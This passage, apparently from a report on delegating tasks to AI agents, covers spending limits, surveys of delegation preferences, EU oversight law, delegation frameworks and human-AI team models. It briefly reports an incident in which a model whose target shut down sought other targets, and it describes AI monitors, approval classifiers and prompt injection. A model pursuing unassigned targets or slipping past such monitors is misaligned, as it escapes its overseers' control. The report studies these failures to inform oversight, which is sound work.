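Limits keep an error small. The owner of the small firm described earlier could cap each of the agent's payments to suppliers at $500. That cap alone would still allow 200 payments of $499, or almost $100,000, so the owner also needs a limit on the daily total. Similarly, a limit on the number of records an agent can change stops a repeated error before it reaches every record.

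A delay gives people time to notice an error before it takes effect. If the bank holds each payment to a supplier until the next morning, the owner can cancel one that looks wrong. A delay doesn't help if nobody checks, and it does harm when the task needs a quick response, such as braking a car.

None of these methods can undo a disclosure. A firm can restore a deleted customer list from a backup, but it can't take back a list that an agent has sent to a stranger. Firms therefore need to be as careful about letting an agent read and share confidential information as they are about letting it delete things, even though reading changes nothing in the database.

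Agents also need an acceptable way to stop. In one of Anthropic's incidents, the model's assigned target had shut down, making the task impossible, and the model looked for other targets. Anthropic replayed that moment with an added instruction allowing the model to end the task without penalty if it gave a valid reason. The model stopped within four turns in every replay.

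## Tasks that call for a person's knowledge, preferences or responsibility

Suppose a couple asks an agent to plan their wedding. It can find a venue, compare caterers and draft a seating plan, but it doesn't know that two of the groom's uncles haven't spoken to each other since a quarrel. Whether to hire a brass band depends on what the couple would enjoy, so the agent can't look up the answer. The couple must also make their marriage vows themselves, however confidently the agent predicts that they will.

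An agent planning a wedding needs the couple for three different reasons. Seating the uncles depends on context, which can be local knowledge that nobody has written down or private information that the agent can't see. Choosing the band depends on preference. The vows involve responsibility, because whoever makes them must have the authority to do so and must answer for keeping them. People often call all of this "human judgment", which obscures how differently better AI would affect each need.

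### Context

The missing facts exist, so someone could supply them. An agent given ten years of family messages would have the information about the boat. Employers could likewise let agents read old emails, follow meetings and keep notes from one task to the next. METR's comparison of an agent to a freelancer on the first day suggests the same remedy, since freelancers soon learn the context they lack at the start.

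Some knowledge is never written down. If two of a groom's uncles have quarrelled, everyone in the family knows, so nobody mentions it to the agent drafting the wedding seating plan. People also can't always tell in advance which facts matter, and the groom may remember the quarrel only when he sees his uncles side by side in the draft. The agent could ask, but only if it suspects there is something to ask about.

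People may also have good reasons to keep information from an agent. A hospital manager who arranges shifts may know that one nurse is having chemotherapy, and the nurse may not want that fact in a system that colleagues can search.

Context is therefore more a problem of access to information than of intelligence. A much more capable agent with the same information could still seat the uncles together, although it might notice that they never stand next to each other in photographs. Of the three reasons, technology seems most likely to weaken this one, though people will often lose some privacy as a result. The person's part can also be very small. The groom can mention the quarrel and leave the rest of the seating to the agent.

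### Preference

A new logo succeeds if the client likes it. An agent can draw fifty and let the client pick, so the client only has to recognise a good one. With enough past choices to learn from, the agent might even predict the client's taste better than the client can. People sometimes misjudge what they will enjoy, as when they book a hiking holiday and then discover that they hate hiking. If an agent's choices left people happier than their own choices did, that would be a good reason to let it choose.

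This argument holds only if people have a preference before they choose. Often they work out what they want by comparing options, so there may be no settled preference for the agent to predict. The agent can also influence the choice by limiting the options, for example by showing a client only blue logos.

People sometimes care about who does a task as well as how it turns out. Lubars and Tan (2019), in *Ask not what AI can do, but what AI should do*, give the example of an aspiring writer, who is unlikely to find even excellent machine-written text as satisfying as writing their own. Better AI can take over more of the work when people want only the result, but it makes no difference to someone who wants to do the writing, unless they change their mind.

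### Responsibility

A judge who sentences a defendant has authority because the law entitles the judge to decide. The judge is also accountable and must give reasons, which a higher court can reject.

Accountability doesn't always require a person to take part in the task. Nobody drives a Waymo taxi, but California could still hold the company to account by barring its cars from freeways. A company can also usually pay more compensation than a driver could. And if an AI gave fairer sentences than judges, keeping the judges would make some people spend longer in prison for the sake of a principle.

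*Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) recounts a February interview in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a similar argument about the use of force. He said democracies may eventually need fully autonomous weapons to defend themselves if their adversaries deploy them first.

The case for keeping a person in the role is stronger for sentencing and the use of force than for taxi driving. Judges and soldiers do things that would be crimes if anyone else did them, and they may do so only because the public has authorised them. Accuracy alone would not give an AI that authority, just as an opinion poll that predicted every election perfectly would still not be an election. Compensation also can't give back a life or ten years spent in prison.

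Judges are rarely punished for a bad sentence, though, so the threat of punishment can't be what makes them accountable. Public reasons, appeals and the power to replace the decision-maker probably matter more, and a legislature could try to provide all three for an AI. Better AI can't by itself remove this reason for requiring a person, but we may lose more by requiring one as AI improves.

### What people preferred in 2019

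Lubars and Tan asked what role people wanted AI to have in 100 tasks from research papers, the media and everyday life. They expected four factors to matter:

- motivation: whether the person finds the task enjoyable, valuable or worth learning
- difficulty: how much effort, expertise, creativity or social skill it takes
- risk: how uncertain the outcome is, how much harm a failure would do and whether someone must be accountable for it
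- trust: whether the person believes the AI is able, understandable and on their side

In a survey by Lubars and Tan, American crowdworkers rated tasks and chose a role for AI in each, on a scale from 1 (none) to 4 (full automation). At 2, the person leads and the AI helps, and at 3, the AI leads and the person helps. One version of the survey asked about doing the task oneself and the other about having someone else do it. The most common answer in both was 2. None of the 100 tasks averaged 3.5 or more, which Lubars and Tan counted as a preference for full automation.

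Trust was the best predictor of willingness to delegate. Belief in the AI's ability had a correlation of 0.52 with willingness in one version and 0.59 in the other, where 1 would be a perfect match. Even the higher figure accounts for only about a third of the variation in people's answers. People were less willing to delegate tasks that needed social skills or creativity. After Lubars and Tan corrected for the number of comparisons, neither accountability nor any other part of risk or motivation had a statistically significant relationship with people's choices.

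Four tasks from the version about doing the task oneself show why a single factor can't explain the answers. The middle three columns show ratings from 1 to 5.

| Task | Someone must be accountable | Enjoyable or meaningful | AI is able to do it | Preferred role for AI (1–4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serving on a jury | 4.6 | 3.8 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Deciding whom to hire | 4.2 | 2.6 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Reading your child a bedtime story | 2.6 | 4.8 | 3.2 | 1.8 |
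| Scheduling a business meeting | 3.2 | 2.6 | 3.6 | 3.0 |

Respondents didn't want AI to serve on juries, but they also thought it would be a terrible juror, so we can't tell from their answers whether they would accept a good one. Their answers about bedtime stories are clearer evidence, because they thought AI could read a story almost as well as it could schedule a meeting, yet they still wanted to do the reading themselves.

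Each average in the table comes from about five people, and individuals often disagreed. Cleaning your house and breaking up with your romantic partner were among the most contentious tasks. The survey also predates today's language models, so its ratings of AI's ability are out of date, though parents' reasons for reading to their children probably still hold.

### What workers wanted in 2025

Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025), in *Future of Work with AI Agents*, surveyed 1,500 American workers about 844 tasks in 104 occupations between January and May 2025. They also asked 52 AI experts what agents could do. To describe how much a task needs a person, they introduced the Human Agency Scale:

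- H1: the agent handles the task entirely on its own
- H2: the agent needs minimal human input to perform at its best
- H3: the agent and the person are equal partners and do better together than either would alone
- H4: the agent needs human input to complete the task successfully
- H5: the agent can't function without continuous human involvement

Higher levels mean more human involvement, the reverse of Sheridan and Verplank's scale.

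Workers wanted more human involvement than experts thought necessary on 47.5% of tasks. The two groups agreed on 26.9%, and workers wanted less involvement than experts thought necessary on the remaining 25.6%. In 47 of the 104 occupations, workers chose H3 more often than any other level. Only editors mostly chose H5.

These answers mix wishes with beliefs, because the question was how much collaboration the task would *need*. A worker who thinks AI is unreliable might choose H4 without wanting to be involved at all. Workers also rated how much they would want an AI to do the whole task if it could, which separates wishes from beliefs better. The average rating was above 3 ("moderately") for 46.1% of tasks overall, but for only 17.1% in arts, design and media. One worker in that group wanted AI to make the workflow less tedious but added, "No content creation."

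Workers' most common reason for wanting automation was to free up time for more valuable work. They were less keen to hand over tasks they enjoyed or tasks whose automation they thought might eliminate their jobs. Their desire to automate a task correlated only weakly (0.17) with experts' views of whether agents could do it.

When asked how they imagined using AI, 28% of workers expressed fears or other negative feelings. Of these workers, 45% doubted that AI was accurate or reliable, 23% feared losing their jobs and 16% felt it lacked human qualities. Better AI would resolve the doubts about accuracy, but it would probably increase the fear of job loss.

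The experts' ratings quickly became outdated. The experts placed only two occupations mostly at H5, aerospace engineers and mathematicians, and OpenAI's mathematics release came less than a year and a half after the survey closed. Workers' wishes may also change as they see what agents can do, but not necessarily at the same speed.

### What European law requires

In some cases the law requires a person to be involved, regardless of what the worker or customer prefers. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A standard example is the automatic refusal of an online loan application.

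Exceptions apply when the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

The rule on automated decisions can still apply when a lender has an employee make the final decision. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on the score when deciding whether to offer a contract.

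The European Commission has proposed loosening Article 22. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, describes the current rule as a general ban and objects that the proposal would abandon it. An early compromise text among member states appeared to drop the change, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups. White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* on October 22, 2026 that the wider package was only then heading into negotiations between the EU institutions, so the existing Article 22 still applied.

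The EU's AI Act approaches the problem through design. Its rule on human oversight, which appears in full in the European Commission's *Article 14*, covers high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Providers must build these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults
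- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output
- stop it safely

Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve each result. But for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces from a distance, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum.

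These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment published that July, delayed them. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now lists start dates of December 2, 2027 for the high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III and August 2, 2028 for high-risk AI built into regulated products.

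### When the person only takes the blame

Suppose a benefits officer has to approve or reject 300 AI recommendations in an eight-hour day. She has 96 seconds for each and must write a justification for every one she rejects. If a family wrongly loses its income, her signature is on the file.

In a 2019 paper, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that the human operator of an automated system can become a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In her account, the operator can similarly absorb the blame for a failure, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

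One of her cases is the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. The autopilot disconnected over the Atlantic after ice blocked the airspeed sensors, and the pilots, who had little practice flying by hand at that altitude, stalled the aircraft. They made serious mistakes, but calling the crash pilot error leaves out how automation had shaped their skills and the emergency they faced.

If the officer can't realistically change the outcome, her presence meets a demand for responsibility only formally. The AI Act's requirement that she remain aware of automation bias would not give her more than the 96 seconds she has. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* quotes a warning that too many people see human oversight as a panacea and stop worrying about the AI once someone is overseeing it.

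An obvious remedy is to give the officer real power. She would need fewer cases, access to the evidence and permission to reject a recommendation without extra paperwork. The AI Act similarly requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. DLA Piper, a law firm, advises recording and analysing overrides. If an office's staff never override anything, either the system is excellent or the reviewers aren't checking its recommendations. The office could find out which by including some cases with known errors.

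Another reply is that the threat of blame makes people careful. Huang and colleagues' delegation model partly supports this, since workers who lose more from a failure have more reason to check. But if they can't catch errors however hard they try, a greater threat only pushes them to do the work by hand or, where that isn't allowed, to leave the job.

It may be fairer to blame whoever chose the system and set the workload. The agency could then answer for wrong decisions without pretending that the officer made them. She may still be able to correct errors she couldn't prevent, by hearing appeals with enough time to investigate and the power to restore payments.

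### The dispute of November 2026

In November 2026, AI company leaders argued publicly about responsibility on a much larger scale. Mills reported on November 25 that some Anthropic employees thought humanity would, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems (AI far more capable than people). In their view, refusing to hand over control becomes irrational or even unethical once AI can demonstrably cure diseases or prevent disasters better than anyone. They compare handing over control to giving up driving once self-driving cars are clearly safer.

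In February, Amodei said that people would want AI to take over decisions on which lives or safety depend. But he has also said that in many cases people would want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that Amodei has often advocated human control and that the company trains its Claude models not to undermine human oversight.

Executives at two rival companies had already spoken against a handover without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, wrote on November 22 that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. Castro (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". Altman also said that offering people a cure for cancer in exchange for all control over their future was "a terrible sales pitch",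 according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026).

Constantin (2026), in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*, reports Amodei's reply that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. Amodei called handing governance to AI "a terrible idea", but had mixed views on letting it complete specific tasks, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software from start to finish. He thought some of this automation might need limits, for example to give people time to adapt to job losses. He also accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control while doing nothing different in their products.

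All three men reject handing governance over to AI, so they disagree about it less than their argument suggests. But Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, thinks the idea is widespread in the industry. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) reports that he told a Harvard audience in October that people in the industry accept it because they think it is inevitable, not because they agree it is good.

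Amodei's distinction explains why the comparison with cars doesn't apply to government. Nearly everyone wants fewer road deaths, so crash records can show who drives more safely. An AI might forecast a tax's effects better than any finance ministry, but no record can show how much growth a country should give up for more equality. Citizens disagree about that, and they need a way to settle it that the losing side will accept.

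In practice, it is hard to separate tasks AI can do alone from decisions that call for a person's responsibility. Sentencing one defendant is a task with a beginning and an end, but it is also an act of government. An AI that decided every benefits claim in a country would complete millions of small tasks and, in effect, set policy on poverty. Building AI is also a difficult case. The Straits Times reports that Claude wrote over 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's codebase in September, while Amodei said he didn't expect it to be safe for Claude to build successive frontier models fully autonomously. He did not specify where the limit should be between writing most of the code and building the models alone.

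One way to sort these cases is by whether people can take authority back from the AI. California could bar Waymo from its freeways, and other drivers could manage without it. A government whose staff no longer knew how to assess benefits claims would find it much harder to switch off its AI. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro quotes, fears that within 5 to 20 years people will no longer understand finance, politics or science. Ministers might then keep every legal power to overrule the AI but be in much the same position as the benefits officer with her 96 seconds.

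## Frameworks that match task properties to a role for AI

Some properties of a task can favour leaving it to AI while others favour involving a person. Handing a hospital patient the right tablet is simple and easy to check, which favours leaving it to a machine, but nobody can undo the dose once the patient has swallowed it. Researchers have published several frameworks for weighing such properties together and choosing a role for AI.

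### DeepMind's eleven characteristics

Tomašev and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, list eleven characteristics to consider before delegating a task to an AI system or a person.

| Characteristic | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Complexity | How many steps the task has and how sophisticated the reasoning must be |
| Criticality | How much the task matters and how bad a failure would be |
| Uncertainty | How unclear the surroundings, the inputs or the chances of success are |
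| Duration | How long the work takes, from an instant to several weeks |
| Cost | What it costs to carry out, including computing and fees |
| Resource requirements | Which tools, data, computing power or human skills it needs |
| Constraints | Which practical, ethical or legal limits apply |
| Verifiability | How difficult and expensive it is to check the result |
| Reversibility | How far someone can undo the effects |
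| Contextuality | How much background the work requires, and how sensitive it is |
| Subjectivity | How far success is a matter of preference |

The list has no weights or formula. Tomašev and colleagues expect whoever delegates the task to balance cost, speed, quality and privacy case by case. They would skip this assessment for short, predictable and unimportant tasks, where the overhead could exceed the task's value.

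Tomašev and colleagues use verifiability to decide how to divide up work. In their "contract-first decomposition", the delegator hands over a task only once it is clear how to check the result. If a part is too subjective or complex to check, the delegator keeps splitting it until each piece matches an available check, such as an automated test. A firm that wants a report on a competitor could delegate the price comparison this way, since someone can look up the prices. Predicting the competitor's next move is harder to split into checkable pieces. For results that remain open to dispute, Tomašev and colleagues suggest a period for challenges, which a panel of experts or AI agents would settle.

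Reversibility affects what an agent may do and how the system should respond if it fails. For routine work that is easy to undo, an agent can have standing permissions, and if it fails, the system can pass the work to another agent. In high-stakes areas such as healthcare, an agent should get access only for the duration of the task and, where appropriate, only after a person approves. If an irreversible and critical task goes wrong, the system should stop immediately or call a person.

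Agents can also delegate to other agents, which makes it harder to tell who is responsible. Tomašev and colleagues therefore propose "liability firebreaks" at points in the chain of delegation. At each one, an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask the person at the top to renew its authority. They would put stricter firebreaks around irreversible tasks.

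### The grid of risk and complexity

Afroogh and colleagues base their framework mainly on a task's risk and complexity. Risk is how bad the consequences of an error would be, and complexity covers both mental effort and ambiguity. Three levels of each give nine kinds of task.

| | Low complexity | Moderate complexity | High complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | Dispensing medication: strict human oversight and fail-safes | Financial auditing: AI flags anomalies and a person decides | Medical diagnosis: a person decides and AI challenges the decision |
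| Intermediate risk | Basic payments: AI helps, with safeguards and human oversight | Inspecting infrastructure: AI looks for patterns and a person oversees it | Marketing strategy: AI proposes options and a person decides |
| Low risk | Approving routine time off: AI acts alone | Standard reports: AI does much of the work, with occasional checks | Brainstorming: a person and AI develop ideas together |

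One framework has three roles for AI. Autonomous AI does a task with little human intervention, such as handling time-off requests. Assistive AI shares the work with a person who keeps the important decisions. Adversarial AI looks for flaws in a person's reasoning, much as a second doctor might question a diagnosis. People's preferences can override the role the framework assigns, for example when patients want a nurse's company even though a machine could do the job just as well.

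### Automation, augmentation or collaboration

*A2C* (Tariq, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2024) presents a framework first developed for cybersecurity teams that watch an organisation's network for attacks. A program first judges whether an alert resembles those the AI was trained on. If so, the AI handles it alone (automation). If not, the alert goes to a human expert, along with any useful context (augmentation). If the expert can't resolve it, the expert and the AI investigate together, each responding to what the other finds (collaboration).

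This design chooses a mode for each alert. In *Towards a criteria-based approach to selecting human-AI interaction mode*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2024) adapted it to choose a mode for a whole task. They drew 18 criteria from earlier research, covering the task itself, its effects on workers and the reasons for considering AI. Each answer scores 0 if it favours automation, 2 if it favours keeping a person involved and 4 if it favours collaboration. The most important criteria, such as high stakes, count up to three times as much as the others.

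Most of the criteria help only to decide whether a person should take part at all. Irons and colleagues propose four signs that collaboration may be better than augmentation:

- novelty: cases differ so much that nobody knows in advance which information will help
- uncertainty: too much doubt remains even after the AI has made its recommendation
- interdependence: changing one part of the task affects the others, so it is hard to split off a piece for the AI
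- innovation: the aim is to discover or create something new

Irons and colleagues tried the scoring on nine scientific tasks. Photographing specimens for a digital collection had the lowest score, 16, and looked suitable for automation. Three tasks scored 35 and looked suitable for collaboration. One of them was choosing new conditions for growing a protein crystal after a promising first attempt. The other five tasks scored between 24 and 30. Irons and colleagues found these clusters after adding up the scores, so the scoring has no fixed boundary for classifying a new task that scores 20.

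### Three tasks in three frameworks

The table applies each framework to three cases: an agent that watches the training of a new AI model overnight and can restart it from a saved copy, a hospital machine that dispenses the drug and dose a doctor has prescribed, and a laboratory's choice of its main research project for the next two years. Afroogh and colleagues discuss dispensing medication in their own work. The other entries apply each framework's rules to a new case.

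| Task | Tomašev and colleagues | Afroogh and colleagues | Irons and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring a training run | The agent acts alone, except on steps it can't undo | AI acts alone if errors are cheap, with more oversight if they are expensive | Automation for routine watching, a person for difficult decisions |
| Dispensing medication | Temporary access, with human approval where appropriate | Strict human oversight | Unclear, and possibly automation |
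| Choosing a research direction | Delegate the parts that someone can check | A person decides, and AI offers ideas or criticism | Collaboration |

The frameworks lead to largely the same advice about monitoring. An agent could restart from a saved copy without asking, because this may waste only a few hours of computing, but it should get confirmation before deleting the saved copies. The frameworks differ in how they treat an agent's track record at monitoring. Tomašev and colleagues could count it under uncertainty, but the grid and the rubric don't account for it. Irons and colleagues deliberately left out how capable the AI is.

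The frameworks disagree most clearly about medication. Afroogh and colleagues consider the possible harm enough to require strict oversight. Under the A2C rubric, dispensing medication looks similar to photographing specimens, which is also routine and fairly predictable. Irons and colleagues marked the photography as high-stakes too, yet it had the lowest score of the nine tasks. So several mild reasons for automation can outweigh one serious reason for keeping a person. They acknowledge that some factors may need to override the total score.

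The hospital cannot tell from any of the frameworks whether the human check on medication would work. It also needs to know how often the machine errs, how often a pharmacist would notice an error, and how often the pharmacist would wrongly reject a correct packet.

All three frameworks keep people involved in choosing a research direction, but they don't specify much of the division of labour. Contract-first decomposition can separate a literature search or a cost estimate from the rest of the work, but the choice between two promising projects remains after every part has passed its check. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of AI agents, gives choosing an informative experiment as an example of a goal that no single test can capture, and calls for an accountable person to judge whatever tests leave unclear.

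Afroogh and colleagues base the AI's role on the risk. The AI would help develop ideas for a cheap pilot study, but would criticise the laboratory's choice if a mistake could be disastrous. AI may not be a useful critic, however, since models in the TASTE tests were poor at judging which of two research proposals experts would prefer.

### Other ways to combine the answers

A framework can avoid the problem with adding up points by letting any one serious risk rule out full automation. *When Not to Automate* (Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica, 2026) proposes a series of five gates for organisations deciding whether to automate a role. The first requires automation to save at least 15% of the cost. The others measure the loss of unwritten knowledge, the organisation's ability to cope with failures, its exposure to regulation and the effect on trust. A role that fails any gate keeps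 some human involvement, however well it does on the rest. In the paper's examples, entering invoices passes every gate, while reviewing the design of complex systems fails because it depends on experience that is hard to write down.

Another option is to multiply ratings, as *VITAL* (2026), a framework for AI agents in drug development, does. It rates risk on a ten-level scale, then multiplies the result by factors for reversibility, transparency and the effect on patients, so a bad rating on one factor increases the whole score.

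For medication, a veto or a multiplier seems safer than a simple sum, because a routine procedure doesn't make an overdose less harmful. But a veto can also keep people involved in a task where they make more mistakes than the machine.

### Whether anyone has tested them

Researchers running a good test would choose the roles before the work starts. They would have some teams follow the framework and others decide as usual, then compare errors, costs and delays. None of the papers that introduce these frameworks reports such a test.

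Tomašev and colleagues offer a proposal without experiments, but other researchers have started to build on it. *AESP* (2026) turns parts of the proposal into a payment system for agents, with eight automatic checks and a queue for human review. *DelegateEval* (2026) extends contract-first decomposition to evaluating agent platforms. This work suggests that engineers can use the ideas, but it doesn't show that following them leads to better decisions.

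Afroogh and colleagues leave validation to future research. Their argument relies on selected studies, which they don't always report accurately. They cite Dai and Singh for a 38% to 68% reduction in missed diagnoses, but those figures are simulated reductions in total expected cost. Their grid also has no axis for whether the person or the AI does better alone, although a 2024 meta-analysis they cite found that this mattered even more than the type of task.

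Tariq and colleagues ran their experiments with simulated experts. On a standard set of images, the AI alone scored 37%, deferring some cases to the simulated expert raised this to 65%, and collaboration reached up to 81%. The tests included categories the AI had never seen in training, so it was bound to do badly on those without help. The gain shows that the method can work when the expert knows things the AI doesn't, but the experiments didn't test how a tired analyst would do with real alerts.

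The trial by Irons and colleagues tested whether researchers could score tasks with the rubric, not whether the recommended mode worked best. Two researchers reviewed each task. They gave opposite answers on about 20% of the scores and partly different answers on another 15%. Many questions allowed only yes or no, which makes opposite answers more likely. Still, two firms could use the rubric on the same task and reach different recommendations.

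The newer frameworks have the same gap. Rodríguez Arias and colleagues set their weights by consensus within Santander bank's AI laboratory. They are comparing their protocol with past automation decisions but have no results yet. Bara (2026) proposes *HAIF*, a framework for teams of people and AI, and also leaves field trials to later work.

Some evidence suggests that people vary AI's role by task even without a framework. Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, applied the Human Agency Scale to almost 250,000 conversations with Anthropic's Claude chatbot. The AI did most or all of the work in 59% of conversations about making slide decks and 5% of those about personal medical guidance. This fits the frameworks' general advice. But people's involvement varied widely within nearly every kind of task, and the study didn't measure whether those who followed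 the usual pattern got better results.

### Whether AI always has a role

Afroogh and colleagues write that in effective collaboration there is "no justification" for people working entirely without AI, because that would mean wasting a valuable resource. But in the same paper they say that AI "should be avoided altogether" in uncertain cases of intermediate risk. They base the second claim on Dai and Singh's model, in which a specialist sometimes does best alone.

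Separating tasks from cases only partly reconciles the two claims. AI might be useful in diagnosis as a whole even if a specialist should see some patients without it, but this distinction doesn't account for another example from Afroogh and colleagues, parents who prefer to read bedtime stories themselves. A resource can be valuable in general and still add nothing to a particular task, or make it worse. The gates of Rodríguez Arias and colleagues are more sensible here because they can lead to keeping the role human.

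### Complexity as models improve

The frameworks use "complexity" to mean different things. For Tomašev and colleagues it includes sophisticated reasoning, while Afroogh and colleagues include ambiguity. Irons and colleagues count steps and pieces of information, and ask separately how the parts depend on one another and how much the situation changes during the work.

Improving models also complicate the advice to give AI the simple tasks. If "complex" means hard for AI, the advice is almost circular, and the tasks it covers change with every new model. If complexity is instead defined by something fixed, such as the number of steps, the advice can go out of date because newer models may handle tasks that still count as complex.

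OpenAI's mathematics release shows how quickly this can happen. Unsolved problems involve novelty, uncertainty and innovation, which all count toward collaboration in the A2C rubric. Yet OpenAI's model solved or made progress on hundreds of them. Neither the rubric nor Afroogh and colleagues' grid has a criterion for how easily someone can check the result, but Tomašev and colleagues' list does. Mathematics is only one field, but it is a good reason to add verifiability to the rubric and the grid.

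The role of AI in museum work may be changing too. In 2024, the A2C rubric recommended augmentation for copying the information on specimen labels into a database. *Automated pipeline for herbarium label digitization* (2026) describes software that automates the whole task for pressed plants, which its developers tried on 450 French specimens. They still found bottlenecks for particular kinds of information, so augmentation may still be right for parts of the label.

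Even verifiability can change while the task stays the same. *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech* (2026) argues that verifiability isn't a fixed attribute of a system, and that an institution should limit an agent's authority to what the institution can still verify. For example, a lender can investigate a complaint about a loan decision if it has a record of which model and data produced that decision, but it may be unable to if it has since replaced the model and kept no record.

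Some frameworks account for change over time. In Bara's, the limit of safe delegation shifts with the system's current ability and the availability of qualified reviewers. Rodríguez Arias and colleagues estimate how each risk will change over one, three and five years. In one example, a role's regulatory risk rises from 0.62 to 0.77 in three years, above their limit of 0.70. The organisation could automate the role now but would have to reconsider by then. Their yearly rates of change are untested estimates.

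### Frameworks as checklists

A framework may be useful even if it can't predict which arrangement will work best. Irons and colleagues say that following their criteria mechanically may be too simplistic. They think the criteria are valuable for "signposting" information that developers should look for, especially developers whose first instinct is to automate everything. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) similarly defends its mathematical model as a way to clarify when an organisation would prefer a person or an AI, not as an estimate of what happens in real firms.

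On this view, the raters' disagreements can be useful even without a validated score. If one hospital manager calls dispensing routine and another doesn't, they may discover that the second is thinking of children's doses, which depend on weight. They can then treat those prescriptions separately.

This defends the questions well but the scores only weakly. Researchers could still test whether teams with the checklist notice more problems than teams without it. People can also use a score to end a discussion as easily as to start one. Rodríguez Arias and colleagues warn that an institution could adjust their protocol to justify cost-cutting "under procedural cover". They propose recording every change to the weights and who approved it, which would help an auditor spot the manipulation but wouldn't show that the original weights were right.

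## Who leads, who checks and who decides in human-AI teams

A hospital that keeps a pharmacist involved when a machine dispenses medication still has to decide what the pharmacist will do. She could approve every packet, watch the machine and stop it when something looks wrong, or handle only the prescriptions the machine flags as doubtful. The table lists eight such arrangements, or team models.

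| Team model | Who does the work | Who checks it | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person approves each action | The AI | The person, before each action | The person |
| A person monitors and interrupts | The AI | The person, while it runs | The AI, unless the person steps in |
| The AI defers some cases | The AI does most, a person the rest | Often nobody, for the cases the AI keeps | Whoever handles the case |
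| Both judge independently | Both | Each is a check on the other | A fixed rule or a third party |
| The AI drafts and a person edits | Mostly the AI | The person | The person |
| The AI criticises a decision | The person | The AI | The person |
| The AI assigns work | People | The AI or a supervisor | The AI decides who does what |
| One person directs many agents | The agents | The person, often with other AI systems | The person sets aims, the agents settle details |

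Many teams mix them. A programmer might edit an agent's plan, then let it run and watch.

### Approving or interrupting

Having a person approve each step an agent proposes suits short tasks in which one wrong step could do lasting harm. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, works this way by default. It asks before every file change and every command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*.

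People tend to stop reading an agent's permission requests, which the programmer Simon Willison calls "confirmation fatigue". If an agent asks permission for 150 actions and each request takes ten seconds to read, reading them all takes 25 minutes, and most of the actions will be harmless. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* cites a 93% approval rate for permission requests. Someone who read every request would also approve 93% if that share of the actions were fine, so a better measure of carelessness is how often people approve actions they should have refused.

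In Claude Code's auto mode, a second AI decides whether to approve each action before it runs, looking for destructive ones such as deleting many files. Willison thinks this is better than constant approval requests, but he notes that auto mode would not have prevented the action in 11% of cases. He worries more about prompt injection, in which someone hides malicious instructions in material the agent reads.

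A person "on the loop" monitors the agent and steps in only to stop or redirect it. Many experienced users of Claude Code work this way. This approach suits long tasks where progress is visible and mistakes are easy to undo.

The person may notice trouble too late, because attention drifts, as Bainbridge warned, and because the system may hide the problem. In *Ten challenges for making automation a team player in joint human-agent activity*, Klein, Woods and colleagues (2004) describe how automation can compensate for uneven lift caused by ice on an aircraft's wings without alerting the crew. The crew may learn of the problem only when the automation can barely compensate, and then have to take over an aircraft that is already hard to control.

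### Dividing the cases or judging them twice

Deferral, in which the AI passes some cases to a person, suits large numbers of similar cases, most of them easy. Anthropic monitors its own agents this way. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that an AI monitor flags about 100,000 records of agents' work each week for a closer look, and the 50 or so with the highest priority go to people.

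If the AI is wrong but confident, the case never reaches a person. Anthropic's reviewers can tell whether the 50 records deserved their attention, but they can't learn from those records what the monitor missed. Checking a small random sample of the other records, like the one in Kiyani and colleagues' method, would help them find out.

An AI and a person can also judge the same case separately, and a fixed rule or a third party then combines their answers. This suits judgments that are important enough to justify making them twice. *AI-enhanced collective intelligence* (Cui and Yasseri, 2024), a review of research on groups of people and AI, gives the example of an AI that diagnoses from medical images alongside a radiologist, and calls an AI in this role a teammate. The two judgments are independent only if the radiologist reaches a conclusion before seeing the AI's.

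Suppose each catches 80% of tumours and wrongly flags 10% of healthy patients, and that their errors are unrelated.

| Rule | Tumours caught | Healthy patients flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Use one judgment only | 80% | 10% |
| Flag the patient if either does | 96% | 19% |
| Flag the patient only if both do | 64% | 1% |

The better rule depends on whether a missed tumour or a false alarm does more harm. But if the radiologist and the AI miss the same faint tumours, flagging every patient that either one flags will catch little more than 80% of tumours, and the hospital will gain almost nothing from paying for a second opinion.

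### Drafting and criticising

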